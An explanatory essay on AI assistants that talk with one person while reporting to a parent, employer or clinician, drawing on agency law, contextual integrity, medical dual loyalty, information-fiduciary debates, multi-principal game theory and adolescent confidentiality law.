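# AI assistants that serve one person and report to another

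## An assistant with a user and an overseer

Some AI assistants talk with one person while a second person, usually a parent, employer, clinician or carer, can read the conversation or receive a summary of it or a warning about it. Companies have built this arrangement into homework tutors, office software, hospital websites and general-purpose chatbots. It raises the question, familiar to school counsellors and company doctors, of what a helper owes to the person being helped and what it owes to the person who has a right to hear about the conversation.

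Three cases show the range.

A 15-year-old uses OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, for homework and sometimes to talk about her friends and her moods. She has linked her account to her father's. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, he can change some of her settings and may receive a warning if she shows signs of serious self-harm, but he cannot read her conversations.

An employee who drafts reports with a chatbot his company pays for might also ask it how to tell his manager about his drinking. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* says that in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, the owner of a company's workspace can access logs of conversation messages. The company can connect those logs to software that gathers evidence for lawsuits or looks for leaks of confidential data. Microsoft also records Copilot prompts and responses in an audit log that administrators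 can search.

A patient describes a persistent cough to her hospital's chatbot before an appointment, and the chatbot sends a summary to her doctor. PatientGPT, which K Health sells to hospital groups, works roughly this way. At Atlantic Health, one of those groups, it carries the conversation and symptom history into the online visit so that the patient doesn't have to repeat herself, HIT Consultant (2026) reports. *PCP-Bot* (Ananda Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research voice chatbot, tested on simulated cases, that interviews people before a primary-care visit and writes a structured summary for the clinician.

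### Users, overseers and the companies behind them

The *user* is the person the assistant talks with and exists to help. The *overseer* is another person or body, other than the AI company, with a right to learn something about the user's conversations, such as the user's father, employer or doctor. A *provider* makes or runs the assistant. An *operator* is a business that builds a product on a provider's model and sets its instructions.

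One party can hold several of these roles. An employer that writes the instructions for its staff chatbot is both operator and overseer. A hospital that buys PatientGPT comes close to this, since it sets out in a "Policy Document" where the chatbot should send patients, as K Health's *The Intelligent Front Door* explains. The 15-year-old deals with OpenAI directly, so there is no separate operator.

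A *report* is any information about the user that the assistant or its provider gives to someone else. An *alert* is a report sent only when a conversation appears to exceed a set level of danger, called the *threshold*.

The last term, *principal*, means someone on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions the agent gives weight to. In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the word this way for itself, its operators and its users.

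### An audience is not yet a principal

The word "principal" comes from the law of agency, the rules about people who act for others. DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* uses the definition in the American Law Institute's restatement of that law, which says that an agent agrees to act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". Both conditions are necessary. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a California ballot measure were not the state's agents when they defended the measure in court. They owed the state no duty of loyalty, and the state could not direct how they ran the case.

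ChatGPT offers adults a role that consists only of receiving alerts about a user. As OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes, a user picks one person who, after accepting, may get a brief message if the user seems to be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious safety concern. The message gives that general reason and encourages the contact to check in, but it doesn't quote the chat. The contact has no power to tell ChatGPT how to treat the user.

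The difference matters because an agent owes duties to a principal. DeMott lists duties to be loyal, to follow lawful instructions, and to make a reasonable effort to supply facts that bear on the agent's work. If the father were a principal in this full sense, the assistant would have reason to tell him about a failed test or a new boyfriend, and he could ask it to find out more. As an audience, he gets what the arrangement promised him, and the assistant has no reason to steer the conversation towards things he would like to know.

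An agent may not pass on a principal's confidential information for someone else's purposes, so when the user is the only principal, every report to anyone else needs a separate justification, such as her consent. Even a principal is not entitled to facts that the agent could supply only by breaching a superior duty to another person. The legal definition of agency concerns agreements between persons, so it applies to an AI model only by analogy, but the analogy is good enough to classify the cases.

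Most real overseers both give the assistant instructions and act as an audience for its reports. The father gives instructions when he sets hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or switches off image generation, but he cannot tell it how to answer tonight's question. The doctor who opens the summary is an audience, although the hospital that employs him wrote the chatbot's rules. Under agency law, what two parties call their relationship does not settle what it is. Similarly, a settings menu may call someone a "supervisor" or "administrator", but that person's role depends on what they can make the assistant do.

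### How the arrangements differ

Arrangements differ first in how much they pass on to the overseer. Parents of children who use Khanmigo, the tutoring chatbot of the nonprofit Khan Academy, can open a transcript of both sides of each conversation, as Khan Academy's *How do I view my child's Khanmigo chat history?* explains. A summary like the patient's leaves some things out and rewords the rest, a list of topics passes on even less, and an alert may contain a single fact. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) describes a list of topics for parents who supervise a teenager's account on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram. The list holds at most ten topics, and each topic appears with all the categories it could cover, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. A parent who taps on Health and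 Wellbeing therefore sees fitness, physical health and mental health, regardless of which the teenager asked about.

What triggers disclosure also varies. Khanmigo parents can look whenever they like. So can an employer with access to the logs, though OpenAI's compliance system keeps them for only 30 days, and a company that wants them longer must copy them. The patient's summary goes out because she has an appointment. Meta's list covers the past seven days and includes questions that the assistant did not answer. An alert goes out only when there is a sign of danger.

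Systems also differ in who decides whether to alert someone. According to Khan Academy's *What safety features does Khanmigo have?*, when the moderation system flags an exchange, it automatically emails the details to an adult connected to the child's account. With trusted contacts, software picks out the conversation and trained human reviewers decide whether to send a message. The model itself could also decide, if an operator let it send messages at its own discretion.

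Users can't easily tell these apart because everything seems to come from one assistant, but the product includes more than the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's rules for model behaviour, lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the other layers and adds that the assistant rarely has information about what safeguards exist outside it. A model could be chatting with the 15-year-old an hour after her father got an alert and have no information about the alert.

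Users know more about some arrangements than others. Khan Academy tells every child with access to Khanmigo in advance that parents can see the chat history, as can teachers and school administrators where they are involved. Under the trusted-contact scheme, ChatGPT also tells the user that it may notify the contact at the time the system flags a conversation for human review. Users may know only part of an arrangement. For example, an employee can lock a chat in ChatGPT Enterprise behind a PIN, but the PIN controls access only inside ChatGPT and does not affect authorised access to the logs. *Covert monitoring* is monitoring that nobody has told the user about.

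Finally, only some users can end the arrangement. The 15-year-old can unlink her account at any time, but OpenAI then tells her father, so she can't leave privately. An adult never has to name a trusted contact. The employee can only take his question elsewhere, because the workspace owner decides whether to grant access to messages.

### Contextual integrity

Whether a report wrongs the user depends partly on what privacy is. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, where a flow is appropriate if it conforms to the legitimate norms of its social setting. On this theory, called contextual integrity, a tenant who shows a landlord their finances loses no privacy, but a priest who repeats a confession violates the confessor's privacy. Nissenbaum rejects the view that privacy is secrecy, which implies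 that every report reduces privacy and that the only question is whether safety or convenience justifies the loss.

Such a norm has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information moves). That condition may be consent, from the subject or a parent, or it may be notice, confidentiality, legal compulsion or sale. Nissenbaum asks for all five parameters because a change in one can be missed when the others stay the same. Street cameras, for example, change the transmission principle because passers-by can no longer see who is watching them, though defenders of the cameras argue that anyone could see the passers-by anyway.

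Suppose the 15-year-old types, "I've skipped lunch every day for three weeks and nobody's noticed." She is both the sender and the subject. The recipient is ChatGPT and, through it, OpenAI. The type of information is her health, specifically her eating. The transmission principle is harder to identify. She may believe she is writing in confidence or, if she remembers accepting the link, that her father will hear only about something serious.

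If OpenAI then alerts the father, a second flow begins, with OpenAI as the sender and a parent as the recipient, on condition that reviewers see signs of serious danger. The type of information also changes, because the father learns that his daughter's activity may indicate a serious self-harm concern, which she never said. Nissenbaum compares such inferences to a food chain, in which higher-order data feed on lower-order data, and she asks whether the norms for the lower-order data are sufficient for what someone infers from them. A topic label such as "Health and Wellbeing" raises the same question to a lesser degree.

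Small changes to the example matter. If the girl had written about a friend who skips lunch, the subject would be the friend, who had agreed to nothing. Designers can also change the transmission principle. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a review of research on young people and AI, suggests requiring a child's consent before their chatbot sends information to a parent's, or letting parents see certain information only for a limited period. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examines how comfortable older adults are with the assistant, their clinicians or their care partners having different types of data. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), the recipient is the police.

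The next step is to compare the flow with the norms. *Privacy in Context*, an online glossary of the theory by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, lists three possible results. The flow may conform to the norms, in which case the analysis stops. It may breach a norm, or there may be no norm that covers it. The last result is likely with chatbots, because a message about skipped lunches resembles something a girl might tell a friend, a school counsellor, a diary or a search engine, and people have different expectations about what a father may learn from each.

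A breach or a gap calls for further evaluation, which considers the interests of everyone affected, then ethical and political values such as autonomy and fairness, and then the purposes of the setting itself. Nissenbaum illustrates the last step with medicine. Patients who fear that information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. The same purpose can support telling health officials about a communicable disease against a patient's wishes. On this view, notice and consent do not guarantee that a flow of information is appropriate, even when the user has clicked to accept it.

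Two disputes about the theory matter for these cases. Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt because she thinks they embody a settled compromise among interests. She acknowledges the objection that norms become established when they suit the powerful, which a teenager or an employee might well raise. The other dispute is about whether to add a sixth parameter, use, as her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged. Nissenbaum has moved towards his view. If the employer keeps its logs for lawsuits and later consults them about a promotion, the use changes even though the same people hold the same information about the same man.

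### Overseeing a person and overseeing an AI

In AI safety, "oversight" usually means that people check and correct the AI system. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to put a very high priority on not undermining this oversight, because training is imperfect and can leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views that people need to find and fix. A father who receives alerts from his daughter's AI assistant is using it to watch over her. Keeping a user's secret from this kind of overseer does not by itself amount to resisting correction, and the case for keeping AI under human control does not support letting parents read their children's chats.

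The same transcript can be used to oversee both the user and the assistant. HealthTech (2026) reports that Hartford HealthCare, a hospital group in Connecticut, can share all PatientGPT conversations with a patient's care team. A second AI agent reviews the chatbot's conversations for quality and safety and checks that they have reached the right place, or a clinician where necessary. A clinician who reads a conversation to find the chatbot's mistakes will also learn about the patient's symptoms and anything else she mentioned.

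## Divided loyalty: whether one agent can serve two people

The employee who asks his company's chatbot how to tell his manager about his drinking wants good advice, and he probably wants the question kept private. His employer may want to know about the drinking. A simple argument concludes that no assistant can be loyal to both of them:

1. A loyal agent puts its principal's interests first.
2. The interests of the user and the overseer sometimes conflict.
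3. When they conflict, the agent cannot put both first.

An agent with both as principals will therefore sometimes be disloyal to one of them.

The third premise is hard to deny. But the argument also assumes that the overseer is a principal, so it doesn't apply to a trusted contact, who only receives alerts. It applies to the 15-year-old's father only to the extent that ChatGPT acts on his behalf. The employer is the clearest case of a principal, since it pays for the chatbot and may write its instructions.

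### What loyalty requires

The first premise describes a strict kind of loyalty. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the agency. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) quotes a narrower definition of loyalty, which forbids an agent to profit from its position without the beneficiary's consent. Under this definition, an assistant could be loyal to two people who want different things, as long as neither it nor its provider gained by favouring one. This condition is hard to meet when the employer is the paying customer.

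Lawmakers could also choose something in between. Richards and Hartzog, in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), consider duties of loyalty that are substantial but less demanding than those of a full fiduciary, someone in a position of trust who must act for another's benefit. So the first premise holds for fiduciary duties but not for every duty of loyalty.

The second premise is true, but it matters more for some overseers than for others. As Erickson notes, parents are themselves fiduciaries for their children. If the 15-year-old and her father disagree about whether he should be told that she skips lunch, they are usually disagreeing about what is good for her. An employer has no comparable duty to put the employee's interests first and might benefit from dismissing him.

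The two people's interests conflict only sometimes, but serving both until a conflict appears and then withdrawing works badly for a chatbot. Once the employee has mentioned his drinking, the message is in the log, and withdrawing doesn't remove it.

### Consent in agency law

Agency law answers more directly by letting the principals agree to share an agent. Without consent, an agent may not deal with its principal on behalf of an adverse party or pass on the principal's confidences. Under the American Law Institute's rules, consent lifts both prohibitions if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's decision. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. A teenager's agreement to alerts about suspected self-harm might meet that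 test, but an employee's agreement to "monitoring" probably would not.

A further rule covers an agent who acts for two principals in a transaction between them, such as an estate agent who represents both the buyer and the seller. The agent must tell each principal about the other and deal with both fairly and in good faith. The agent must also tell each of them any other facts that would reasonably affect their judgment, except facts they already know or have said they don't want to know. This answers the original argument by changing what loyalty requires, because the buyer and seller have each given up the right to come first in exchange for a right to fair treatment.

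A rule that agents must disclose whatever would reasonably affect a principal's judgment suits house sales better than private conversations. A daughter's skipped lunches would reasonably affect her father's judgment, so an assistant that owed him this disclosure would have to tell him about them. He could waive the right by saying that he wants to hear only about serious danger, which is roughly what a parent accepts with alerts. A duty to keep the daughter's confidence might also override his claim, but then somebody would have to decide which duty comes first. Her consent may not be valid either, because a person can act as a principal only where she would have the legal capacity to act in person.

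Consent can also be a formality. Drouillard, writing about Canadian home sales in the law journal *Appeal*, argues that clients' consent to dual agency is often neither informed nor truly obtained, because brokers routinely rely on standard forms. He adds that the agent may pursue a commission at the expense of one or both clients. An employee who has to accept the company's software terms to do his job is in a similar position, and he can't change employers as easily as a buyer can change brokers.

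Employers have their own reason to be careful about treating a chatbot as their agent. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), what an agent knows in connection with its duties generally counts as the principal's knowledge in legal relations with third parties. Suppose an employee tells the chatbot that a stair rail is loose, and a visitor later falls. If a court applied this rule to the chatbot by analogy, the company might count as having known about the rail even if no manager had read the message.

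### Double agents in medicine

Doctors face the same problem, often with patients who had little choice about seeing them. Physicians for Human Rights' *Dual Loyalty & Human Rights In Health Professional Practice* (2002) defines dual loyalty as a conflict between a clinician's duties to a patient and obligations, real or perceived, to a third party such as an employer, an insurer or the state. Psychiatrists call this being a "double agent", as in Szasz's *The psychiatrist as double agent* (1967). According to the American Mental Health Foundation's *Mental Health and the Law, Part 2*, ethicists of that decade adopted the metaphor for a psychiatrist who was both the patient's therapist and the state's policeman.

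One remedy is to separate the roles and tell people which one they are dealing with. The *European Psychiatric Association policy paper on ethical aspects in communication with patients* says that a psychiatrist who assesses someone for a court or for fitness to work must tell the person that a third party is involved and that there is no doctor-patient relationship. The American Medical Association gives similar guidance to doctors who examine people for businesses or insurers. As *Research Participant Bill of Rights* summarises it, the doctor discloses the tie to the third party and explains how the role differs from a physician's usual one. The doctor must still protect the person's health information and mention any unexpected findings.

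A warning works less well when the same person performs both roles. *A Proposal to Address NFL Club Doctors' Conflicts of Interest* describes doctors employed by American football clubs who treat players and also examine them to help the club judge whether they are fit to play. A player with a sore knee may find it hard to separate the two roles. *Ethical issues across different fields of forensic science* describes a psychologist whom a court ordered to treat a sexually abused child and to send it periodic reports. When the alleged abuser complained that she had ignored the guidelines for forensic work, she replied that they did not apply because her role was therapeutic, although her reports still went to the court. In court-mandated treatment generally, staff have to care for the patient and protect the public in the same sessions, as *Forensic mental health professionals' perceptions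 of their dual loyalty conflict* explains, so the two roles cannot be completely separated.

Assigning the two roles to different people can still leave the harm in place. In 1997 a provincial health department asked a teaching hospital in Cape Town to refuse treatment to illegal immigrants and report them to the authorities. The hospital's ethics committee concluded that this was not a job for health professionals, and the hospital gave it to clerical staff. Physicians for Human Rights criticise this solution because the immigrants still faced discrimination and being reported. Software companies can make the same mistake. If a classifier and a team of reviewers send an alert to a user's father, he receives the same message as if the model that chatted with her had sent it.

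The other remedy is to rank the duties. Physicians for Human Rights puts loyalty to the patient first and allows departures only under exceptions set in advance by a competent standard-setting body. It says clinicians should tell the patient about any departure and, without such an exception, should not weigh the state's interests against the patient's rights themselves. The group accepts some familiar exceptions, including warnings to protect other people and reports of communicable disease, and it thinks whether they are morally acceptable depends on how fairly and openly the interests were balanced.

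Ranking the two parties answers the argument differently from consent. The clinician's duty to the third party was limited from the beginning, so keeping the patient's confidence breaks no promise to anyone. The lower-ranked party must accept second place, and much depends on who writes the exceptions. AI companies also rank the instructions their models receive, but a medical exception is supposed to come from a body that understands medical ethics and is free of undue influence, and an employer that writes its own chatbot's exceptions hardly meets that standard.

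### Information fiduciaries

These replies assume that the helper already owes the user something, which is disputed for most online services. Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, proposed that the law treat some of these services like doctors, lawyers and accountants, who may not use a client's sensitive information, or disclose it to third parties, to the client's disadvantage. Haupt (2020), in *Platforms as Trustees*, quotes Balkin's definition of an information fiduciary as a person or business that has taken on "special duties with respect to the information" it obtains in a relationship.

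Balkin wanted a company's duties to depend on its service and on the kind of trust and dependence it encourages, so Facebook would not owe exactly what a psychotherapist owes. The duties might also permit disclosure with the user's consent. His idea was a proposal for reform. The LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* observed that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under the common law, and saw the idea's value as a model for legislation.

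Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubted that the information fiduciary model could work. Their best-known objection, as they put it in *Symposium*, is that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. They also point out that Facebook supplies a communications network instead of expert judgment, and that most of its users can't give informed consent because they don't understand how it uses their data.

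The objection about expertise is weaker for chatbots. The patient with the cough is asking for something like expert judgment, and she can't get it without describing her symptoms. The objection about consent still applies fully, especially where users know only part of an arrangement.

Tuch (2021), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies to the argument that a company cannot be loyal to its users because its directors owe loyalty to shareholders. Corporate law places fiduciary duties on the directors, while Balkin would place duties to users on the company, so each has only one set of fiduciary duties. Directors must also see that the company obeys the law, including any law that protects users. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock already serve customers as fiduciaries while their directors owe loyalty to shareholders.

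Tuch's reply seems right about shareholders, but it doesn't help with overseers. He accepts that a real conflict can arise when one fiduciary owes duties to two clients with competing interests, as large financial firms often do. A provider that owed fiduciary duties to both the employee and his employer would be in that position.

Erickson extends the fiduciary idea to chatbots, arguing that designers who make a chatbot behave like a trusted adviser take on an adviser's responsibilities. He allows that the legal duty could fall on the companies instead of the software. He expects critics to object that a chatbot is only a tool, that the standard is impractical, or that a protective assistant would override its users' choices. He answers the last objection by saying that a fiduciary could refuse to help with egregious acts and still give an adult information about vaping.

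Under his proposal, a chatbot would have to disclose a conflict of interest, remove it, or refuse service because of it. For example, a company chatbot might decline to discuss an employee's drinking and explain why. It could pass on what a user had told it only with that user's explicit permission, except in extraordinary circumstances such as a criminal investigation.

This rule would forbid much of what overseers now receive. An employer could not read the logs merely because it owned the workspace, and a parent would need the child's permission to open a transcript. The rule is less clear about the alert to the 15-year-old's father. She agreed to link the accounts, but that may not be explicit permission for this particular message. If it isn't, the alert would have to fall under the exception for extraordinary cases, and Erickson's one example does not settle whether a risk of self-harm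 qualifies.

### Two principals in numbers

Economists and computer scientists have studied the problem with formal models. Suppose the assistant has learned about the skipped lunches and has three options. The numbers, invented for illustration, show how good each result is for the daughter and for her father.

| The assistant's choice | Daughter | Father | Sum | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
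| Tell the father nothing | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Send him a brief message | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Send him the transcript | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

No choice is best for both people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that acts for several people and must learn their preferences by watching what they do. The designer gives it a rule for combining those preferences. In the example, the assistant tells the father nothing if the rule is to maximise the sum, but sends the brief message if the rule is to make the worse-off person as well off as possible. The designer can't derive the right rule from the mathematics, so they have to choose one, and that choice determines whose interests come second.

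Both rules give people a reason to mislead the assistant. Under the sum rule, the father can act as if the transcript were worth 11 to him, which raises its total to 11. He then gets the transcript, which is worth 8 to him, instead of silence, which is worth 1. Under the other rule, the daughter can act as if the brief message were worth 0 to her. The assistant then stays silent, which is worth 9 to her, instead of sending the message, which is worth 5.

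Better design can't fully remove this problem. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard about rules that give every person a best strategy whatever the others do. When people care much more about what the robot does later than about the demonstrations themselves, a rule without randomness has this property only if it allows just two outcomes or lets one person decide. Always ranking the user first lets one person decide. It removes the father's reason to exaggerate, because nothing he does affects the result.

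The researchers also tested a common learning method on two simulated people in a small grid world. The second person did best by acting honestly when the two had similar tastes, but did better by misrepresenting their own tastes when the first person valued something quite different.

People have more reason to demonstrate their preferences honestly when the demonstrations directly affect them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) proves that if people care enough about these direct results, every rule becomes safe from this kind of manipulation. In a vote with three voters and three options, the share of preferences that give someone a reason to mislead falls from a third to a ninth when voters care as much about the direct results as about the final outcome. A settings page offers little of this protection, because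 a parent can tick "send me everything" without giving anything up.

A different model, *common agency*, fits the provider better than the assistant. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston set it out in 1986. In it, several principals independently offer one agent rewards, and the agent does what suits it best given all the offers. In the example, the daughter would pay up to 9 to have the assistant say nothing rather than send the transcript, and the father would pay up to 7 for the opposite. If both could pay a provider that cared only about money, she would outbid him. If he were the only customer, he could buy the transcript for 1.

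Having more than one overseer makes things harder still, because each one's best rule may depend on the other's. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (2026) gives an example in which two principals set rules for responding to reports. The first does best by using the reports when the second ignores them, and by ignoring them when the second uses them. The second does best by doing whatever the first does. Whichever rules they choose, at least one of them would do better by switching, so a school and a parent with separate settings might not settle on a stable arrangement either.

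### What the models leave out

In these models, a broken promise matters only if it lowers someone's payoff. If the transcript were worth 20 to the father, the sum rule would have the assistant send it even after promising the daughter that it would not. Consent and confidentiality, which are central to agency law and medicine, count only through their effect on payoffs.

The example also begins after the daughter has mentioned her lunches, so it leaves out her decision to mention them. Real users often decide what to type with some idea of who might read it. The people in an assistance game can mislead the robot about what they want, but the model doesn't include anyone withholding a fact because the robot might pass it on.

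Suppose the daughter can keep the matter to herself. She then gets no help, so her silence is worth only 3 to her and 1 to her father. If the assistant always sends him transcripts, confiding is worth 0 to her, so she says nothing and he gets 1. If it sends only brief messages, confiding is worth 5 to her, so she speaks and he gets 4. The father therefore does better by giving up transcripts, even though the result he values most is the one where she confides and he receives the transcript.

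He may not keep to that choice. Once she has confided, the transcript is worth 8 to him and the brief message only 4, so he has a reason to ask for more. *Principal-agent problem with multiple principals* (2019) finds a related difficulty in a model where several principals compete for one agent. The principals' problems are time-inconsistent, meaning that the plan that is best at the start may not be best later. If the daughter expects her father to change the rule, she will stay silent from the beginning. So the brief message helps either of them only if the provider would refuse his later request and she has reason to believe it would. Doctors who treat adolescents have studied how much young people hold back when they expect a report.

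## Conditional confidentiality in adolescent medicine

Suppose the father of the girl who skips lunch takes her to a check-up. Her doctor faces the same problem as the assistant, because the girl needs help and her father has some claim to know how she is. Doctors handle this with *conditional confidentiality*, which means they promise to keep what a patient tells them secret, with exceptions they explain before the patient confides in them.

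### A visit to the doctor

The doctor usually talks with father and daughter together and then asks the father to step outside. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2024), the professional body of US children's doctors, recommends time alone with the adolescent at every visit. According to the Society for Adolescent Medicine's *Confidential Health Care for Adolescents* (2004), doing this every time shows the family that it is a standard part of care, so the father has no reason to suspect that something is wrong.

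The doctor explains the limits of confidentiality before asking anything sensitive, so that the girl knows them when she decides whether to mention her lunches. The doctor might say that their conversation will stay private unless someone is in serious danger or is hurting the girl, and that the girl would hear about any report before it was made. The Society wants clinicians to explain this to parents too, and to be as clear as possible about what they can't keep private.

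The Society's exceptions cover suspected abuse, a suspected risk of suicide or homicide, and infections that doctors must report to health authorities. Many US states also expect therapists to protect people whom a patient threatens, a duty that began with California's *Tarasoff* case. The Society also accepts that a doctor may sometimes tell a parent about serious drug dependence or a life-threatening eating disorder. It calls this "justified paternalism" and allows it only if the central goal is to protect the adolescent's life and there is reasonable evidence that her capacity to choose for herself is impaired.

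Three weeks of skipped lunches would probably not meet those conditions. But the doctor can weigh the girl, take her pulse and ask what she eats at dinner, and the findings might change the doctor's mind. The Society considers it wrongly paternalistic to tell the father merely because it would be good for the girl. It also thinks a doctor who keeps quiet because telling him would be awkward is putting her own needs first. If the doctor decides to tell him, she should first explain why to the girl and let her help choose how he finds out.

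Usually no exception applies, and the doctor tries to help the girl tell her father herself. She asks what the girl thinks would happen if he knew, points out what the girl might gain by telling him, and offers to join the conversation. She also asks why the girl is reluctant, because some adolescents have good reason to fear violence or being thrown out of the house, and another trusted adult may be a better choice. When the father comes back in, the doctor can give them both general advice, perhaps about regular meals at that age, that she has chosen because of what the girl told her. She doesn't say why she chose it, though an attentive father might guess.

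The Society, now called the Society for Adolescent Health and Medicine, reaffirms in *Confidential Healthcare for Adolescent Minors and Young Adults* (2025) that confidentiality is essential in care for sexual health, substance use and mental health, and asks families as well as professionals to protect it. The Academy also tells doctors to encourage adolescents to share important information with their parents, as far as the adolescent agrees to.

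Many visits don't follow this routine. *Evaluating the Preliminary Efficacy of the TRUST Intervention on Alone-Time and Communication* cites a survey analysis in which only 40% of US adolescents had time alone with the clinician at their last visit. A doctor writing for the American Academy of Family Physicians describes a patient who denied any sexual activity, apparently with a parent in the room, and later tested positive for gonorrhoea. In mental health care, a study that *A Matter of Trust* reviews found that most adolescents had never discussed confidentiality with their provider.

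### Gillick competence and the mature minor

The doctor's promise would do little to protect the daughter if her father could demand the notes. In England, his right to control her care weakens as she matures. The leading case is *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985). Victoria Gillick, a mother of several daughters, challenged government guidance that let doctors in exceptional cases give contraceptive advice to girls under 16 without their parents' consent. The House of Lords ruled against her by three votes to two. Lord Scarman held that the parents' right to decide on treatment ends when the child has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what the doctor proposes.

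This test, called Gillick competence, depends on the decision as well as the child. The same 15-year-old might be competent to accept counselling but not to refuse hospital treatment for anorexia. Lord Fraser, who also ruled against Mrs Gillick, set out conditions specific to contraceptive advice. One is that the doctor cannot persuade the girl to tell her parents or to let the doctor tell them, so an English doctor also has to try to involve the parents.

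Another mother, Sue Axon, later argued that parents should be told before their daughters received advice about abortion. In 2006 the High Court rejected her claim and held that parents have no right to be notified once the young person is competent to decide.

The nearest American equivalent is the mature minor doctrine, under which a minor can validly consent to treatment herself if she is mature enough to understand it. In *Cardwell v. Bechtol* (1987), Tennessee's Supreme Court applied it to a 17-year-old who had gone to an osteopath about her back without her parents' consent. The court held that whether a minor is mature enough depends on her age, ability, experience, education, judgment and demeanour, and on the risks of the treatment. It presumed that children under seven lack capacity, and that those over 14 have it unless the evidence shows otherwise.

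### Consent laws and the HIPAA rule on parents

American doctors rely more on statutes. According to the Society for Adolescent Medicine, every state has laws that let some minors consent to some care. A law may cover minors based on their circumstances, such as being married or living apart from their parents, or based on the type of care, such as contraception, treatment for drug use or mental health services. The details vary widely between states. *Reproductive behaviors among school-based health center clients in New Mexico* reports that all minors can consent to contraceptive services in 23 states and the District of Columbia.

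The Society gives two reasons for these laws. Some minors are mature enough to decide, and others would not seek certain essential care if a parent had to be involved. The second reason rests on a prediction about what a minor will do if her parents must know, so it applies even if she isn't mature.

Consent also affects who can read the record. Under HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health information, a parent is normally the child's "personal representative" and can see the child's records much as an adult patient sees her own (45 CFR 164.502(g)). The main exceptions are care to which the minor lawfully consented herself, care that she can lawfully get without a parent's consent and that a court or another authorised person approved, and care for which the parent agreed that the minor and the clinician could speak in confidence. A clinic can also refuse to recognise a parent as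 the representative if it reasonably believes that the parent has abused the child or may endanger her, and judges that refusal is in her best interests.

Even when an exception applies, what a parent can see depends first on state law. Suppose the girl sees a therapist about her eating. If her state lets 15-year-olds consent to this care and she has done so, her father is not her representative for it. The therapist must still tell him if state law requires it, may tell him if state law permits it, and must not tell him if state law forbids it. If state law doesn't address the question, a licensed health professional decides. If the father arranged the therapy and the law required his consent, he can normally see the record, unless he agreed at the start that his daughter and the therapist could talk privately.

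Records of treatment for drug or alcohol problems have stronger protection. *Adolescent Substance Use Screening in the Emergency Department* explains that a separate federal regulation forbids disclosing them, even to parents, without the minor's written consent.

Several states have recently given parents more control over their children's health care. In 2024 Idaho passed a law that requires a parent's consent for most health services to minors and gives parents access to their children's health information. Tennessee, which had recognised the mature minor in *Cardwell*, passed a Families' Rights and Responsibilities Act the same year with similar provisions on consent and records. Alabama raised its general age of medical consent from 14 to 16 in 2025. Also in 2024, a federal appeals court held that the federal family planning programme, which had long offered teenagers confidential contraception,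 did not override a Texas law giving parents the right to consent. What a teenager tells a doctor may therefore be private in one state and open to a parent in another, so a doctor who explains the limits of confidentiality has to know which state's rules apply.

### What teenagers hold back

Ford, Millstein and colleagues tested the effect of promising confidentiality in *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997). They randomly assigned 562 students at three suburban California high schools to hear one of three recordings of a doctor's visit. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one recording, promised confidentiality with exceptions in another, and did not mention it in the third. The students then filled in an anonymous questionnaire.

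Of the students who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, drugs or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard none. The share who said they would go back to this doctor was 53% with no promise, 62% with the conditional promise and 72% with the promise of complete secrecy.

The conditional promise therefore seems to produce about half the gain that a promise of complete secrecy does. The ten-point gap between the two promises is unlikely to be due to chance. The nine-point gap between the conditional promise and no promise is less certain, because the published counts imply that chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. The students were also judging a stranger in a recording, and a doctor who doesn't mention confidentiality is different from one who reports to parents.

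Reddy, Fleming and Swain surveyed 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin for *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health* (2002). If the clinic had to tell their parents that they were seeking prescribed contraceptives, 59% said they would stop using all the sexual health services, delay tests or treatment for HIV and other infections, or give up some services. The Society for Adolescent Medicine notes that about half of the girls surveyed would stop using the clinics altogether, and that only 1% of those said they would also stop having sex. The rest would have continued to have sex with less effective contraception or none.

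The survey also found that 11 percent of the girls would delay or drop tests or treatment for infections, although the questionnaire made clear that parents would hear only about contraceptives. A narrow reporting rule may therefore discourage people from talking about subjects it does not cover. For example, a girl who knows that her father could get an alert about self-harm might also stop telling the chatbot that she feels lonely.

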